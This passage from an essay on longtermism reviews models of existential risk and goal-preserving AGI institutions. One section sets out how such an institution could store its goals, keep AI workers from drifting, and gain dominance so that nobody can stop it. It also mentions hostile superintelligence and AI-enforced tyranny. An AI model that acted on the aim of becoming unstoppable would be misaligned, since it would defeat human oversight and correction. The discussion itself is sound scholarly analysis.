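Reducing existential risk does more good than the health programmes if r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 per year (one every 7,400 years) with space settlement, or 0.000000012 per year (one every 83 million years) without it. Tarsney finds the first threshold plausible but the second extremely demanding. But his assumptions are cautious. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and civilisation on Earth became 100 times as valuable, the second threshold would rise to 0.006 per year.

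The last column matters most for lifeboat proposals. An action can be well worth taking for its effects over the next million years and still have no effect by the time the Sun dies, in about five billion years. Even if a cancelling event happens only once every billion years on average, the chance of an effect lasting that long is about 0.7 per cent.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, and there is the same chance that r would then be one in a million or less, the expected benefit is at least 47 times that of the health programmes. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast populations of simulated minds raises this figure above 10¹¹. But nearly all of the larger figure comes from the scenario that combines settlement, rare cancelling events and simulated minds, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹². One reviewer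 put the chance of simulated minds or of travel at 80 per cent of light speed as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident. He concludes that the case for focusing on the far future is strong for people who accept fanaticism, but may be less secure for those who don't.

### Why high risk makes safety less valuable

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe it is very high, perhaps 20 per cent this century. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that this belief weakens their case. If the risk stays that high, a civilisation that survives this century will probably die out soon afterwards.

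His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r. A civilisation that survives this century can expect a total value of v/r, counting this century. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. The expected benefit is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of civilisation, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth half a century if the risk is 2 per cent, but only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 per cent.

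The gap between the value of reducing a high risk and a low one is larger if civilisation grows. If the value of a century grows as the cube of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, but 75 billion times when it is 0.02 per cent. Lasting improvements aren't enough by themselves to support the argument either, because in the model without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

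Reducing this century's risk could have enormous value, however, if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

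The second term is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The next table assumes that r is 20 per cent and the action cuts it by a tenth this century. The first three rows follow Thorstad's figures, and the last applies his formula to a future that lasts a billion years on average.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
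|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |
| 0.00001% | 160,000v | 27,000v | 3.7v |

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the safety after it has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares this with someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die, and should put more effort into enjoying the time they have.

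### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect lasting safety. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped, but Thorstad says they don't explain why this should happen soon or reduce the risk enough. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments care about harm outside their borders. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population would then have at most 20 times as many people to protect, but the risk might need to fall by a factor of thousands.

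Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, risk in his model rises for a while and then falls towards zero fast enough to leave a chance of surviving for billions of years. That decline would satisfy the condition for a finite sum.

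Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, although the greatest dangers probably come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, suggests that population growth in the model matters less than the assumption that safety research quickly and exponentially reduces risk.

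The third reason to expect a short dangerous period is space settlement. Thorstad accepts that it would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would probably not leave a colony on Mars alone. Settlements light-years apart might be safer, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away, which is too late to keep the period short.

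*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an online reply, argues that humanity, like other species, is more likely to survive if it spreads widely. Some settlements might also deliberately isolate themselves, and even a few survivors could have a long future.

The arithmetic supports this reply if disasters stay local. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying out each century, and otherwise founds one more. The group then has an 89 per cent chance of lasting forever, although the risk to each settlement never falls. But if each century also brings a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys them all, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about a third, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

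Doubling every century would also produce about a million settlements in 2,000 years, which is hard to imagine when the nearest star system is more than four light-years away. More settlements might even increase the danger. If each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-million chance per century of triggering vacuum decay, at least one would probably trigger it in the first century.

A more general reply is that nobody knows whether high risk will continue. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 10 per cent per century and give a 1 per cent chance to almost complete safety. They should then put humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries at about 1 per cent, rather than the 0.003 per cent that would follow if the risk were certain to stay at 10 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that the danger ends after two centuries would make the action worth at least 1,600v, based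 on the last row of the table. Thorstad's argument shows how much depends on lasting safety, but someone can accept it and still think a modest chance of such safety justifies a great deal of effort.

### Could superintelligence provide lasting safety?

Thorstad leaves out the important possibility that a superintelligence might end the dangerous period by managing every other existential risk, because he says the question is too complicated for his paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another online reply, suggests that a benign superintelligence with no rivals might do this, but only if its protection were permanent. It adds that the danger from AI may not return every century, since that risk may be over if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence.

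Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that such protection could last. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that anyone will build them.

1. **Store its goals exactly.** Human traditions change as each generation passes them on, but a computer can keep identical copies in many places and correct errors by comparing them. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the computer keeps three copies and takes a majority vote, it gets the bit wrong only about 3 times in a trillion. With eleven copies, the chance is about 5 in 10³⁴.
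2. **Keep acting on them.** Goals on a disk do nothing by themselves. AI systems would have to interpret them in new situations, and learning from experience might change what those systems wanted. The institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI before important decisions, reset its workers often, or let many AIs with different experiences vote.
3. **Prevent anyone from stopping it.** The institution would need military and economic dominance, which it might get if most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. It could then watch for rivals and dangerous weapons, and spread into space before the Sun destroyed the Earth.

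The argument also assumes that somebody first learns to give an AI the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even then, a stronger alien civilisation, a Big Rip or the end of usable energy could stop the institution. The institution could therefore protect a lifeboat plan for a very long time, but it would not by itself be a way to survive the end of the universe.

Error correction works best against random damage. If the original goals contain a mistake, every copy contains it too, and a majority vote will confirm it. Identical systems may also share a weakness that an attacker could exploit, or an unfamiliar situation could trigger, in all of them at once. AIs with different designs would be less likely to fail together, but more likely to disagree about what the goals mean.

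*Survival Strategies* likewise notes that relying on intelligence to survive causes problems when the survivor can modify itself. An institution could avoid these problems and keep its goals stable by forbidding some kinds of learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention halting philosophy or even technological progress as extreme options. But an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

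### Preserving the wrong thing

A system that can preserve good values for a trillion years can also preserve bad ones. A government that watched everyone, stopped rivals from forming and kept people from leaving for other stars would remove the usual ways of escaping or replacing a tyranny. A dictator's death often gives people another chance to change the regime, but a dictator who could put exact copies of an AI in charge would remove that chance too.

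The same system could also end conscious life. If its designers tell it to preserve civilisation but don't mention experience, it might replace people with efficient machines that feel nothing and protect those machines from every threat. Or the designers might ask it to preserve consciousness but rely on a mistaken theory of which machines are conscious, in which case its backups would preserve that mistake too.

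The designers could reduce this danger by letting later generations change the goals, but that would also make the goals less likely to last. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each century that someone repeals the goal of surviving the end of the universe, it will probably be gone within 100,000 years. That risk may be worth accepting, because people could restore the goal later, whereas they might never be able to correct a mistake in a permanent goal.

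### Lasting effects other than extinction

Forethought uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that only the survival of civilisation matters in the long run, because wars, empires and even dictatorships eventually pass. It points out that this view oddly implies that preventing an AI from killing humanity has little lasting importance, since the AI would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. For anyone who cares about consciousness, it would matter a great deal whether that AI had any experiences.

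Forethought thinks civilisation could enter a state this century that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. This could happen through institutions that AGI enforces, or through the division of space. If settled star systems are as easy to defend as Forethought expects, the first division of the stars could be permanent, and so could the values of whoever receives each share. Negotiations before the first ships leave might then determine whether a group that values conscious life controls 10 or 20 per cent of the reachable stars forever.

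Less permanent events could influence the outcome. In one of Forethought's examples, a dictator secures power for ten years, finds a way to stay for another twenty, and in that time obtains the AGI that makes the regime permanent. Decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, or about the goals of the first AGI systems, could have similar effects. Forethought suggests temporarily banning claims to resources in space and putting expiry dates on major international agreements, so that governments have to renew them.

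Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction. This has been true of most such changes in history, but if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, AGI could make some as permanent as extinction. How soon that might happen is a matter of judgment. Forethought's estimate that permanent change is as likely as extinction does not come from a model or a record of similar events.

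Tarsney also points out that an action makes a lasting difference only if the same result would not have come about later anyway. Preventing extinction meets this condition as long as no other civilisation would have replaced ours. Giving an AI the goal of surviving the end of the universe may not meet it, because a civilisation that cared about its members could adopt the same goal at any time in the next billion years. Choosing that goal now would matter mainly if the first superintelligence were about to make some other goal permanent.
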